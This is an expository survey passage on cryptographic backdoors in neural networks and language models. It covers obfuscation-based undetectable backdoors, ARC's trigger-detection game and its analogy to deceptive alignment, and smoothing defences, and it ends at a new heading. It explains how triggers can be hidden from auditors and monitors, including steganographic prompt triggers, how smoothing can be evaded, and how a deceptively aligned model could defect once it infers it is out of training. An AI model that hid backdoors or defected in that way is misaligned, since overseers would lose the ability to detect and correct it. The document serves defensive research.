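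Efficient obfuscators give a somewhat stronger guarantee. Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed in 2007 that efficient iO is equivalent to "best-possible" obfuscation, according to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026). This means iO(C) leaks no more than any other circuit of similar size that computes the same function, so if some such circuit hides the password, iO(C) hides it too.

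For more than a decade, nobody had a candidate iO construction that worked for all circuits, until Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed one in 2013. Early constructions turned a formula of size s into an obfuscated program of size about s^10.92. Later ones reduced this to s⁵, which is still on the order of 10¹⁵ for a formula of size 1,000. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai proved that iO for all circuits follows from well-studied hardness assumptions. Their proof guarantees only that the overhead is polynomial, so it could still be large.

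### The two obstacles

Goldwasser and colleagues had doubted in 2022 that obfuscating the signature check would be enough, and there are two obstacles. First, a backdoored model and its clean original disagree on every trigger that changes the output, so the second condition does not cover the two models. Second, an obfuscated network is made of simulated logic gates, so an auditor would immediately tell it apart from ordinary trained networks.

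Kalavasis and colleagues added a new step to the proof to handle triggered inputs, on which the backdoored and honest networks disagree. Obfuscation also makes a network look unusual, so they changed the clean reference distribution to one in which the honest networks are obfuscated too.

### From network to circuit and back

The attack has five steps, and an honest supplier carries out all of them except the third.

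1. Train a network f in any way, with inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Convert f into a Boolean circuit C that reads the first k binary digits of each input number. If f is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than L times the change in the input, the rounding costs at most L/2ᵏ in accuracy.
3. Add a hidden check to C, which gives a backdoored circuit C̃.
4. Obfuscate the circuit.
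5. Convert the obfuscated circuit back into a network of ReLU units.

The last step is difficult because a ReLU network's output varies continuously with its input, but binary digits jump, as when 0.0111… becomes 0.1000…. The network therefore runs the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of the input, where n is the number of coordinates, and outputs the median result. At least n + 2 copies are far enough from a jump for the network to read their digits correctly, so the median is reliable.

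The attacker keeps the first k′ binary digits of each input number as content and overwrites the rest with the trigger, which changes each number by less than 2^(−k′). With k′ = 10, that is less than a thousandth of the input's range.

However, in the proof, k is large enough for a single number to hold the entire trigger. With a 128-bit seed (explained below) and a 512-bit signature, each input would need at least 640 bits beyond those that hold its content, whereas ordinary networks compute with 16- or 32-bit numbers. An attacker could spread the trigger over many coordinates instead, but a loan application with five fields would still need 128 spare bits in each field.

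### What each ingredient does

The hidden check divides the input into the content w, a string p and a signature σ. The backdoored circuit computes

C̃(w, p, σ) = c if PRG(p) = PRG(s\*) and σ is a valid signature on w,

C̃(w, p, σ) = C(w, p, σ) otherwise,

where c is the output the attacker wants, such as an approval.

PRG is a pseudorandom generator, a fixed public function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from true randomness. Here it turns λ bits into 2λ bits. One-way functions are enough to build one. The attacker picks a secret seed s\* and writes only PRG(s\*) into the circuit.

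Kalavasis and colleagues explain why they use the generator rather than Boolean satisfiability. With satisfiability, the circuit would contain a logical formula, and any assignment of true and false values that satisfied it would open the backdoor. Deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is hard in the worst case, but for any particular satisfiable formula there is an auditor with a satisfying assignment built in. Undetectability requires problems that are hard when drawn at random, which the generator provides.

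The seed alone would make the backdoor undetectable but replicable, because anyone who saw one doctored application could copy s\* into another. The signature ties each trigger to the application's content and, as in 2022, makes the backdoor unelicitable. The circuit that Kalavasis and colleagues define contains only the public key, so reading it would not help a forger. They nonetheless write that non-replicability also depends on the obfuscation, because a reader could otherwise see the secret key.

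### The proof as a chain of models

The proof introduces a third model and shows that an efficient auditor cannot distinguish it from either the honest model or the backdoored one.

1. **The honest model, iO(C).** It contains no check.
2. **A model with a dead check, iO(Cᵣ).** The circuit Cᵣ has the same check as C̃, except that it compares PRG(p) with a truly random string r of 2λ bits. The generator has at most 2^λ possible outputs among 2^(2λ) strings, so the chance that any seed produces r is at most 2^(−λ), or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for λ = 128. Otherwise the check can never pass. Cᵣ then agrees with C on every input, and the obfuscator's guarantee applies.
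3. **The backdoored model, iO(C̃).** The only change is that PRG(s\*) replaces r. Anyone could take a string of unknown origin, build it into the check, obfuscate the circuit and show it to the auditor. An auditor who noticed the change would therefore be telling the generator's output from true randomness, which is infeasible by assumption.

The auditor's total advantage is at most the sum of its advantages at the two steps, both of which are negligible. Converting the circuits into networks doesn't help the auditor, because the conversion uses no secrets.

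The dead check overcomes the 2022 objection because it lets the proof apply the obfuscator's guarantee only to two circuits that behave identically, one with no lock and one whose lock has no key. The generator then hides whether a key exists. If every honest supplier put a dead check with a random string into its models, the generator alone would hide the backdoor and nobody would need obfuscation.

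The written proof does not address the difference in size between C and C̃. The obfuscator's guarantee covers only circuits of equal size, and C is smaller. Honest suppliers would have to pad their circuits with idle gates before obfuscating them, or size alone could reveal the backdoor. Padding is easy, but it means that every honest network in the comparison has enough spare room for a backdoor.

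### What the theorem covers for language models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. Tokens have no low-order digits in which to hide a trigger, so the 2024 paper also assumes that the attacker has a steganographic function, a method of hiding a message inside another text. Formally, this is a pair of functions σ and σ⁻¹ (σ no longer stands for a signature) such that σ⁻¹(σ(t, m)) = m for every prompt t and every message m of a fixed length.

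The delivered model contains two complete language models, an honest f and a malicious f̂. It decodes each prompt with σ⁻¹ and feeds the result to the generator. If the generator's output equals PRG(s\*), f̂ produces the answer, and otherwise f does. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if one-way functions, iO and a steganographic function all exist, no efficient auditor can tell this combined model from an honestly obfuscated copy of f, even with all the weights. The attacker can use any model they can train as f̂, but the honest copy must be padded to the size of two language models.

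The theorem establishes less about the trigger than about the weights. The definition of a steganographic function requires only that the message can be recovered, so the altered prompt need not keep its meaning or look natural. A function that overwrote the whole prompt with a code would qualify. Kalavasis and colleagues leave the design of a good function to others, but they suggest typos as an illustration, with a normal spelling standing for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need a prompt of at least 128 words, about 64 of them misspelt. A person reading the prompt would notice the misspellings, and a spelling corrector would destroy the trigger.

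This version also has no signature, so anyone who obtains a triggering prompt and knows the decoding method can extract the seed and reuse it. Kalavasis and colleagues left open even how to define non-replicability for text. The theorem also covers only the prediction of a single token. f̂ stays in control for a whole answer only if the decoder can still recover the seed as the model's output is added to the text.

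### Honest models that contain obfuscated circuits

Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models in this comparison must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them contrived. This was less obvious in the first version of the 2024 paper, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Learning and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024), which presented the result as a backdoor for deep networks in general. Its definition allowed a procedure called Perturb to rewrite the honest model without changing its behaviour, and the auditor then had to tell the rewritten model from the backdoored one. The later version put "Obfuscated Neural Networks" in the title and made obfuscation an explicit assumption about how honest suppliers work. It describes essentially the same construction more accurately.

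Kalavasis and colleagues defend the assumption on commercial grounds. Suppliers want to stop competitors from copying their designs and outsiders from extracting private training data. Software companies already distribute programs as machine code for similar reasons. A company that now offers a model only through an online service could publish an obfuscated copy, and customers would pay to run it themselves.

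This argument relies on more than iO provides. The claimed benefit, that the published copy reveals nothing beyond its answers, is the virtual black-box property, which Barak and colleagues proved impossible in general. iO guarantees only that the company's published network reveals no more than the least revealing circuit of similar size with the same behaviour, and nobody has shown how much that circuit would reveal about the training data or the design.

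The objection does not refute the proof, but it limits who is affected by the result. Today's public checkpoints have ordinary weights in a standard architecture, so the theorem does not apply to them. For now, an auditor loses nothing by refusing every obfuscated model. Goldwasser and colleagues had asked for a backdoor with both properties in a "natural" training procedure, and training followed by obfuscation hardly qualifies. The theorem would matter if obfuscated models became normal, because buyers could not check them by inspection.

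### What obfuscation costs in 2025 and 2026

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and the main reason is the amount of computation and code that obfuscation requires. When Jain, Lin and Sahai's result appeared, Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) estimated that fairly simple calculations would take several days and huge blocks of code.

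Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, is making the most determined attempt to reduce the time and storage that obfuscation requires. The Zero Knowledge podcast's newsletter interviewed two of its members and reported in *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A program with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so a complete table of its outputs fits on a few lines and is already a perfect obfuscation. By comparison, a small CIFAR-10 photograph contains 24,576 bits.

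Even the team's working code left out much of the construction. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, said that the program encrypted a fixed key instead of the entire circuit, supported only linear operations in its main computation, and lacked the hashing step that turns a weaker form of obfuscation into iO. The team might also have overestimated the security of its chosen parameters.

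The full scheme requires far more computation. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025; last revised June 2026) still describes iO as far from practical. Most earlier schemes start from functional encryption, in which a special key reveals one function of the encrypted data and nothing else. To turn this into obfuscation, they repeat the encryption for every input bit. Diamond iO replaces the repeated encryption with matrix multiplication, which by the paper's estimate makes this part at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster.

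But the matrix multiplications that the new method speeds up account for less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the estimated running time of the obfuscated program. If they took a nanosecond, running the program on one input would take more than 10²⁴ seconds, or about 30 million billion years. The rest of the time is spent on decryption, which the new method does not speed up.

PSE's roadmap for 2026, *Machina iO*, set a target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits by the third quarter of the year. The roadmap describes this as the first practical iO beyond the scale of a lookup table. Meeting the target would be a large advance for cryptography, but obfuscating a neural network would still be a long way off.

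Schemes that need less computation also tend to rely on less established assumptions. According to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), every current candidate based on lattices relies on new and non-standard assumptions, many of which cryptographers have broken. Diamond iO needs a new assumption called all-product LWE.

Kalavasis and colleagues left open whether an attacker could achieve white-box undetectability with something weaker than iO. In 2026, Choudhary and colleagues and Bogdanov and colleagues published constructions that use no obfuscation.

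## 2024: When a defender can recognise the trigger as it arrives

The auditors in the last two sections have only the model to examine. But a backdoor does no harm until somebody uses it, and then the defender has the triggering input as well. In September 2024 Christiano and colleagues, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, worked out when this extra information is enough to recognise a trigger. The answer depends on how expressive the model's class of functions is and how much computation the defender can do.

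### The game

The game concerns a class F of functions that take n bits and return 0 or 1, for example all decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves. It has four steps.

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x\*, chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and the chance that it disagrees with f on an input drawn from D must be at most ε.
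4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives, either f with a fresh random input x or f\* with the trigger x\*. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender gets the full description of the function and can run it on more inputs drawn from D. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A defender who guesses wins half the time. Christiano and colleagues call F ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

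The tax authority's fraud detector can illustrate this game. The outside company has an honest detector f. A taxpayer picked at random offers a bribe, and the company delivers a detector f\* that passes this person's filing and classifies nearly all other filings as f would. When a filing comes in, the authority must decide whether the detector is classifying it as f would.

The game does not cover Snoogle's signature backdoor. A loan application drawn at random almost never contains a valid signature, so the doctored applications are not random draws from D, and the theorems below do not apply to them.

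### Why the trigger must be random

If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that agree on most inputs and pick an input where the functions differ. A defender would have no way to tell which function was the original. Christiano and colleagues use a very simple class of functions to show that drawing the trigger at random doesn't solve this if the attacker sees it before committing to the original function f.

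The indicator function of a string a, written I(a), returns 1 on a and 0 on every other string. Let F contain all the indicator functions on n bits, and let D be uniform. An attacker who sees x\* first can declare f = I(x\*) to be the original, draw another random string b, and deliver f\* = I(b). The two functions differ on only two of the 2ⁿ inputs. Whether the defender receives f with a random input or f\* with x\*, they see a function whose single 1 is in a random place, together with an unrelated random string, so no method can tell the cases apart better than guessing. The attacker wins by removing an exception from the original function, whereas a real backdoor would add one.

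Under the actual rules, the attacker commits to f = I(a) before the trigger x\* is drawn at random. The trigger almost certainly differs from a, so f returns 0 on it and f\* must return 1, which only I(x\*) does. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function returns 1 on the input received. This fails with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a million for 20-bit strings.

### What a defender with unlimited time can achieve

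The general result uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class, which is the largest number d such that, on some set of d inputs, the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For the indicator functions, d is 1, because on any single input some of them return 1 and others 0, but none returns 1 on two different inputs. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post that accompanied the paper.

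In a class with a low dimension, a function's values on a modest number of inputs largely determine its values elsewhere, so an attacker will find it hard to change one value without changing others. This is easier in a class with a high dimension.

Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence a defender with unlimited computing time can reach is 1 − Θ(dε) or ½, whichever is larger, where Θ(dε) means a quantity within a constant factor of dε. Some defence achieves at least 1 − 15dε, and no defence can exceed the larger of 1 − ½(d − 1)ε and ½. With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, the best confidence lies between 98.5% and 99.955%.

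The upper limit comes from an attack in which the attacker takes d inputs on which the class can produce every pattern, gives each of d − 1 of them probability ε, and gives the last one the remaining probability. The attacker sets the values of f on the d − 1 rare inputs by coin flips. If the trigger is one of these, the attacker delivers the function that differs from f at the trigger and agrees with it on the other d − 1 inputs. The values still look like coin flips, so the defender can only guess. In the example, the trigger is one of the nine rare inputs 0.09% of the time, and the defender guesses wrong half of those times, or 0.045% overall.

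### Learning the function again and voting

The defender receives a function f′ and an input x′ without knowing which pair has arrived. The defence that achieves 98.5% tries to predict what the original function would have returned on x′. If f′ returns something else, x′ is probably a trigger.

1. Draw about 2,000 inputs from D and compute f′ on each.
2. Use these 2,000 examples, and not f′(x′) itself, to predict the value on x′.
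3. Repeat with fresh samples many times. Reject if more than half the predictions disagree with f′(x′), and otherwise accept.

For the second step, Christiano and colleagues use a prediction method that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. Given m − 1 examples of a function from a class of dimension d, the method is wrong about a new random input with probability at most d/m. Here that bound is 10/2,001, or about 0.5%.

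The sample must be large enough to give good predictions but small enough that it probably includes no input on which f\* differs from f. If it does include one, the prediction may reproduce the backdoor. At ε = 0.0001, a sample of 2,000 includes such an input at most 20% of the time, but a sample of 20,000 could include one 86% of the time.

Voting reduces the error caused by the 20% chance that a vote is contaminated. Each vote uses fresh samples, so the chance that a quarter or more of the votes are contaminated falls exponentially with the number of votes. With 1,400 votes, which take 2.8 million samples in all, it is below 0.1%. Voting cannot remove the error from inputs that are hard to predict from any sample. Every vote uses the same x′, so if x′ is hard to predict, most of the votes may be wrong together. In the example, hard inputs make the defender fail at most 1% of the time on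 an honest pair and 2% on a backdoored one, which averages to 1.5%.

Steve Hanneke and colleagues had used the same voting scheme in 2022 against data poisoning. Christiano and colleagues adapted it to attackers who can replace the function with any other in the class.

For large networks, the guarantee covers only extremely rare backdoors. The bound 1 − 15dε beats guessing only if dε is below 1/30. If d is a billion, ε must be below about one in 30 billion, so a backdoor that affects one input in a million is far too common for the guarantee to cover. ARC points out that VC bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks. In practice, networks learn from far fewer examples than the bounds suggest, which also helps a defence based on learning.

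An appendix describes an alternative that needs no retraining. The defender draws a single function h at random from the class, with a probability that falls exponentially with the share of inputs on which h and f′ disagree, and rejects if h(x′) ≠ f′(x′). Replacing f with f\* barely changes which functions the defender is likely to draw, so the attacker has little influence over what h returns on the trigger.

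Formally, the probability of choosing h is proportional to P(h) · exp(−m|h − f′|), where |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which the two functions disagree, P is a starting distribution over the class, and m controls how closely h must resemble f′. Replacing f with f\* multiplies the probability of any h by at most exp(2mε), which is about 7.4 when m = 1/ε. For a suitable P, the method achieves a confidence of 1 − O(dε · log(1/dε)), so it loses a logarithmic factor, which is about 7 when dε is 0.001.

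Christiano and colleagues think this method is more promising in practice than relearning. It needs only one draw, and a defender might approximate it by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of the network they already have. Nobody has proved that the approximation keeps the guarantee.

### Efficient defenders, and defence without learning

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so no one could run the theorem's defence on a large class. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if, for any target confidence 1 − δ, some polynomial-time method reaches it whenever ε is below one over some fixed polynomial in n and 1/δ. The definition needs this limit because a large enough ε defeats even defenders with unlimited computing power.

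They then compare this with PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a standard notion of learning that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm, given random examples of any function in the class under any distribution, will with high probability return a hypothesis that is nearly always right. The error can be made as small as desired, and the hypothesis need not belong to the class.

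Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender uses the learning algorithm to make the predictions in the voting scheme. For 99% confidence, it is enough to set the learner's error and failure probability to about 0.0008 each and take 922 votes. The attacker's ε must be small enough that most training samples contain no input on which f and f\* differ.

The reverse is false, at least in the random oracle model, an idealised setting in which every program can consult the same infinite table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues construct a class with one function for each n-bit key K. The function's value on x is the table's entry for K followed by x. Nobody can learn such a function, because the entries already seen give no information about the others. But any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f\* close enough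 to f, and a defender wins by accepting everything.

The defender succeeds here only because the class contains no backdoors to detect. Christiano and colleagues therefore add functions that each differ from an original one at a single input. Every function in the larger class comes with a description that lists its key, one special input and the value on that input. The attacker can now always insert a backdoor, but the defender can read the description and check whether x′ is the special input. The defender can thus detect actual backdoors even though the class is still impossible to learn. However, the class is contrived, since each function's description openly lists the exception.

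They conjecture that one-way functions are enough to build an example without a random oracle, using a pseudorandom function instead. This is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The difficulty is that two keys of an arbitrary pseudorandom function might give nearly identical functions, which would make the attack possible again.

### How obfuscation hides the trigger

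If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, then no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attack uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. The owner of a key K can "puncture" it at an input x\* to produce a weaker key that gives the right value everywhere except at x\*. Even someone who holds the punctured key cannot tell the true value at x\* from a coin flip. Such functions can be built from any one-way function.

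Let C(x) be the one-bit output of the function with key K. The attacker makes D uniform and uses an obfuscated circuit for C as the original f. After seeing x\*, the attacker writes a new circuit that contains the punctured key and is hardcoded to output the wrong bit, 1 − C(x\*), on x\*. Obfuscating this circuit gives f\*, which differs from f only on x\*, one of 2ⁿ inputs.

To prove that the defender cannot tell the two cases apart, Christiano and colleagues move from one case to the other in three steps, much like the chain of models Kalavasis and colleagues used.

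1. The defender starts with f and a random input. Since x\* is itself a random input and f does not depend on it, replacing the input with x\* changes nothing.
2. Replace f with an obfuscated circuit that contains the punctured key and the correct bit C(x\*). This circuit agrees with f on every input, so the obfuscator's guarantee applies.
3. Replace the correct bit with the wrong one, which gives f\*. A defender who noticed would be able to tell C(x\*) from its opposite using only the punctured key, and the definition of puncturing rules this out.

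An efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing, even when given the trigger. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because polynomial-size circuits have VC dimension at most polynomial in n, while ε is 2⁻ⁿ. An efficient defender who had K could also win, by computing C(x\*) and comparing.

The theorem rules out a single efficient defence that works for all circuits, but it implies much less about a fraud detector trained on tax filings. The honest function in this attack is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, which by design has no pattern that anyone could learn from examples, whereas a detector trained on data must have learned some pattern. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, adds that the attacker here writes the function directly, unlike someone who can only poison training labels.

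ARC also suggests that the attack might need only a pseudorandom function whose punctured key hides the punctured point. If so, more efficient iO would matter less to this result than to the backdoors of Kalavasis and colleagues.

### Decision trees and the depth of a leaf

Christiano and colleagues also wanted a natural class for which defence is easier than learning, and chose decision trees. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, branches left or right depending on its value, and returns the 0 or 1 written at the leaf it reaches. Its size is its number of leaves. The result requires D to be uniform, meaning that every input bit is an independent fair coin flip.

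The defence runs the tree on x′, counts the different bits it reads before reaching a leaf, and rejects x′ if the count is too high. A leaf at depth k, which the tree reaches after reading k different bits, receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. To change the tree's behaviour on only a few inputs, the attacker therefore has to put them in a deep leaf, which few other inputs reach.

Suppose the tree has at most s leaves and the defender wants to win with probability 1 − δ. The defender rejects if the depth k satisfies 2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/s. For 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.01, the defender rejects at a depth of 17 or more. A balanced tree of this size has a depth of about 10.

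The rule rarely applies to honest inputs. Each leaf that deep receives at most a fraction δ/s of these inputs, and there are at most s such leaves, so together they receive at most a fraction δ.

Triggers almost always trip it. The two trees disagree on every input that shares a leaf with x\* in both f and f\*, because they disagree on x\*. If those leaves have depths k and k\*, an input needs to match x\* on at most k + k\* bits to land in both, so such inputs make up at least a 2^−(k + k\*) share of all inputs. The attacker has promised that this share is at most ε. The trigger is a random input, so its leaf in f is probably shallow, and its leaf in f\* then has to be deep. The argument works when ε is below δ²/s², which is one in ten billion for the tree in the example.

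The defence takes about as long as running the tree once and uses no samples from D. No learning algorithm could be that fast, since it would have to look at many examples. For this argument to work, the trigger must be random. An attacker who could choose x\* could pick an input in a deep leaf of f and give f\* a shallow leaf there.

But the advantage over learning is only speed, because a defender can also learn these trees efficiently under uniform inputs. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes an algorithm by Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour that learns trees of size s in polynomial time if it can query the function on inputs of its choice. The defender has the tree, so it can answer these queries by running it. Learning from random examples alone seems harder. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025)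 cites a superpolynomial lower bound of n^Ω(log n) for learners that use only statistical averages of the examples.

In November 2026, Vardi's *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can PAC learn decision trees with as many leaves as input bits under arbitrary distributions, provided the learning-with-errors problem cannot be solved much faster than by known methods. This is stronger evidence of hardness than earlier proofs gave, because they needed less standard assumptions. If someone found an efficient defence for these trees under arbitrary distributions, they would be a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues had called finding such a class a central challenge for later research. The depth defence is not enough because it works only when the distribution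 is uniform or close to it. Without independent bits, a leaf at depth 17 might receive half of all inputs. Christiano and colleagues suspect that methods like theirs could extend to some non-uniform settings, but they do not prove it.

### The open question about shallow circuits

Christiano and colleagues proposed another candidate, the class of polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows only like log n, so that a signal passes through few gates between input and output. They asked whether this class is efficiently defendable under reasonable hardness assumptions. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an answer.

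Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that shallow circuits are not efficiently learnable if a problem related to RSA encryption is hard. Under that assumption, an efficient defence for shallow circuits would supply the missing natural example of a class that can be efficiently defended but not efficiently learned. A proof that no such defence exists would mean that attackers can hide triggers in much simpler programs than the known attack requires.

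Recent work has strengthened the case that these circuits are hard to learn. *Pseudorandom Functions in NC1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (Ding, Jain and Komargodski, 2026) constructs pseudorandom functions of logarithmic depth from three standard assumptions, including ordinary learning with errors. A class that contains pseudorandom functions is hard to learn for the same reason that the random table was. The class may still be defendable, because an attacker copying the attack on general circuits would also need the punctured and obfuscated versions of these functions to be shallow.

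A defence for shallow circuits might inspect how the circuit computes its answer, as the depth rule does for trees. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic. An obvious idea is to look at the inputs to every gate and reject if some gate receives a combination that would be very rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a counterexample. For four bits, it compares

f = x₄x₃ and f\* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃,

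where ∨ means "or" and writing two terms side by side means "and". The functions disagree only on the input 1110. The same pattern works for any number of bits n, with a single input on which the functions disagree. Yet on random inputs every gate in f\* receives each possible combination at least one time in eight, however large n is, so nothing unusual happens at any gate when the trigger arrives.

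Multiplying out the brackets turns the formula for f\* into x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃, which exposes the backdoor because the first term is exactly the check for the trigger. With n bits, that term is true on a random input with probability 2^−(n−1). A defence might therefore rewrite a formula before inspecting it, but nobody has shown how to find the right rewriting in general, and obfuscation is designed to make it hard to find.

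### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues studied this game more out of interest in deceptive alignment than concern about dishonest suppliers. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

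In the analogy, f is a model that is cooperative everywhere, and f\* is one that only appears to be. D is the distribution of training inputs, and the trigger is an input that signals a chance to defect. The two models behave almost identically in training, as f and f\* do in the game. Detecting the trigger at the moment of use also makes sense, because the developer can run a monitor alongside the model and step in when the monitor raises an alarm.

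The bound on ε is plausible too. ARC argues that if the two models disagreed on much more than a 1/d fraction of training inputs, where d is the VC dimension, ordinary training would encounter the disagreements and remove the bad behaviour. This assumes that training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A deceptive model that survives training should therefore have a small enough ε for the first theorem to apply.

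The comparison with deceptive alignment is weakest in how it models the attacker. Deceptive alignment, if it happens, is produced by ordinary training, not planted by someone. Treating the training process as an adversary is a cautious assumption, but an adversary with no restrictions always wins the game, and the restriction that Christiano and colleagues chose does not fit. They require the backdoor to work on a randomly drawn input, whereas a deceptive model would defect when it inferred that it was no longer in training.

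This undermines the voting defence in particular. Voting works because a fresh sample probably misses the trigger, so the relearned model behaves like the original function f. But a model trained from scratch on similar data might become deceptive for the same reasons as the first model, and then every vote would match the first model's output. ARC thinks that other ways of replacing a "strange" function with a more "normal" one may fail too, because they could favour deceptive strategies. Working out the situation and acting accordingly is a general strategy and may be simple to represent. Christiano and colleagues have somewhat more hope for the blurred version of the function, which might even reveal odd behaviour present in f from the start.

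They expect mechanistic defences to transfer best. If a monitor could detect the network's internal signal that an input is not from training, how the trigger arose would not matter. The only example they prove is the depth rule for decision trees, which is far from a rule for neural networks.

ARC argues that the impossibility result for circuits is still relevant to trained networks, even though training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function. Trained networks are already obfuscated in an informal sense, because researchers still cannot explain most of what happens inside them. ARC also sees a possible way around this result. In the circuit attack, a defender who knew the secret key could easily recognise the trigger. A developer who watches a model being trained may have similarly useful information, which an auditor who receives only the finished weights lacks.

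ARC proposed several changes that would bring the game closer to the real problem. The attacker might have to learn the original function from a dataset, or have limited computing power. The attacker might be allowed to choose any trigger that met a condition requiring a lot of computation to check, much as a model might have to reason at length to conclude that it was safe to defect. Or the defender might see a record of the attacker's computation, which would correspond to a record of training.

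ARC's later research has followed the last of these ideas more than the others. In June 2026 Michael Winer of ARC wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if a model could be obfuscated, and that ARC plans to note new structures in the network as training creates them. He described mechanistic anomaly detection, the more direct goal of recognising when a model produces a good-looking output for the wrong reasons, as "mostly on the back burner", and said that nobody has yet stated it as a precise mathematical conjecture.

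## 2024 to 2025: Making a model safe without finding the backdoor

The defences in the last section judge the incoming input. Mitigation instead gives the bank a usable answer without relying on the model's direct output for the application. The bank runs the model on other inputs and works out the answer from those outputs. Smoothing uses inputs close to the application, while a method from 2024 draws them from all over the input space, which is much safer.

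### Averaging over noisy copies

Smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within a distance

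R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of the input. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. If only 60% of the copies agree, R drops to 0.13.

The theorem assumes nothing about the model, so it also holds for a backdoored one. A trigger that moves the input by less than R cannot change the smoothed answer. However, Alam and Saalmann note that a client cannot rely on adding noise to increase R. A larger σ increases R directly, but it also blurs the classifier and pushes p towards ½, where R is zero.

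Smoothing is poorly suited to the Fourier-feature backdoor from 2022. A key on ten coordinates has length 6.3, so a certificate at p = 0.99 would need σ of about 2.7. In a network with 64 inputs, noise of that size typically shifts the argument of each cosine by about 22 full turns, which makes the answers on the noisy copies little better than coin flips. Collins and colleagues did not test smoothing on their implementation, but this calculation suggests that it would make the classifier useless as well as remove the backdoor.

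The certificate also varies from input to input, and a classifier always has some inputs close to a boundary. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues obtained a guarantee for every input by turning to regression, where the model h returns a number between −1 and 1 and the smoothed model h̃ returns the average over the noisy copies. Their theorem has two parts:

- For any two inputs, |h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖, however maliciously someone built h.
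- The average error of h̃ exceeds that of h by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input coordinates. This part assumes that the inputs are uniform over some region and that the true function is L-Lipschitz.

A client who doubts the assumptions in the second part can measure the error of h̃ on held-out data. The client has to estimate the average by sampling. By the paper's bound, an estimate within 0.1 of the average with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 runs of the model, and one within 0.01 takes about 106,000.

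In the paper's example, L is d^(−3/4), h has average error ε, and the client sets σ to ε·d^(1/4). Smoothing then at most triples the error, and an attacker needs on the order of √d bit flips to change the output much. The constants make this guarantee weaker at ordinary sizes. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, the theorem guarantees that the output stays within ¼ only for changes of length up to 0.03, but flipping one bit coded as ±1 is a change of length 2. With this choice of σ, the theorem covers a single flip only when d exceeds 10¹¹.

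### How an attacker gets around smoothing

An attacker can use a trigger larger than the radius. A 512-bit signature typically flips about 256 bits, which is a change of length 32 in the same coding. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem guarantees nothing if the attacker knows σ and can make much larger changes without anyone noticing. They expected other checks to catch changes that large.

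The attacker can also make the model give the wrong answer on every input near a chosen one. This suits the secret list in the tax example, because the people on it do not have to alter their filings. Nearly all the noisy copies of a favoured person's filing get the wrong answer, so smoothing returns that answer with a large certified radius, which guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is right.

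An accuracy test would not reveal the corruption. If the inputs fill a ball in 100 dimensions, a ball with half the radius contains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume, about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The attacker may not need to control the training program. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which attackers defeated smoothing by poisoning an honest trainer's data.

### A simulator that never sees the model

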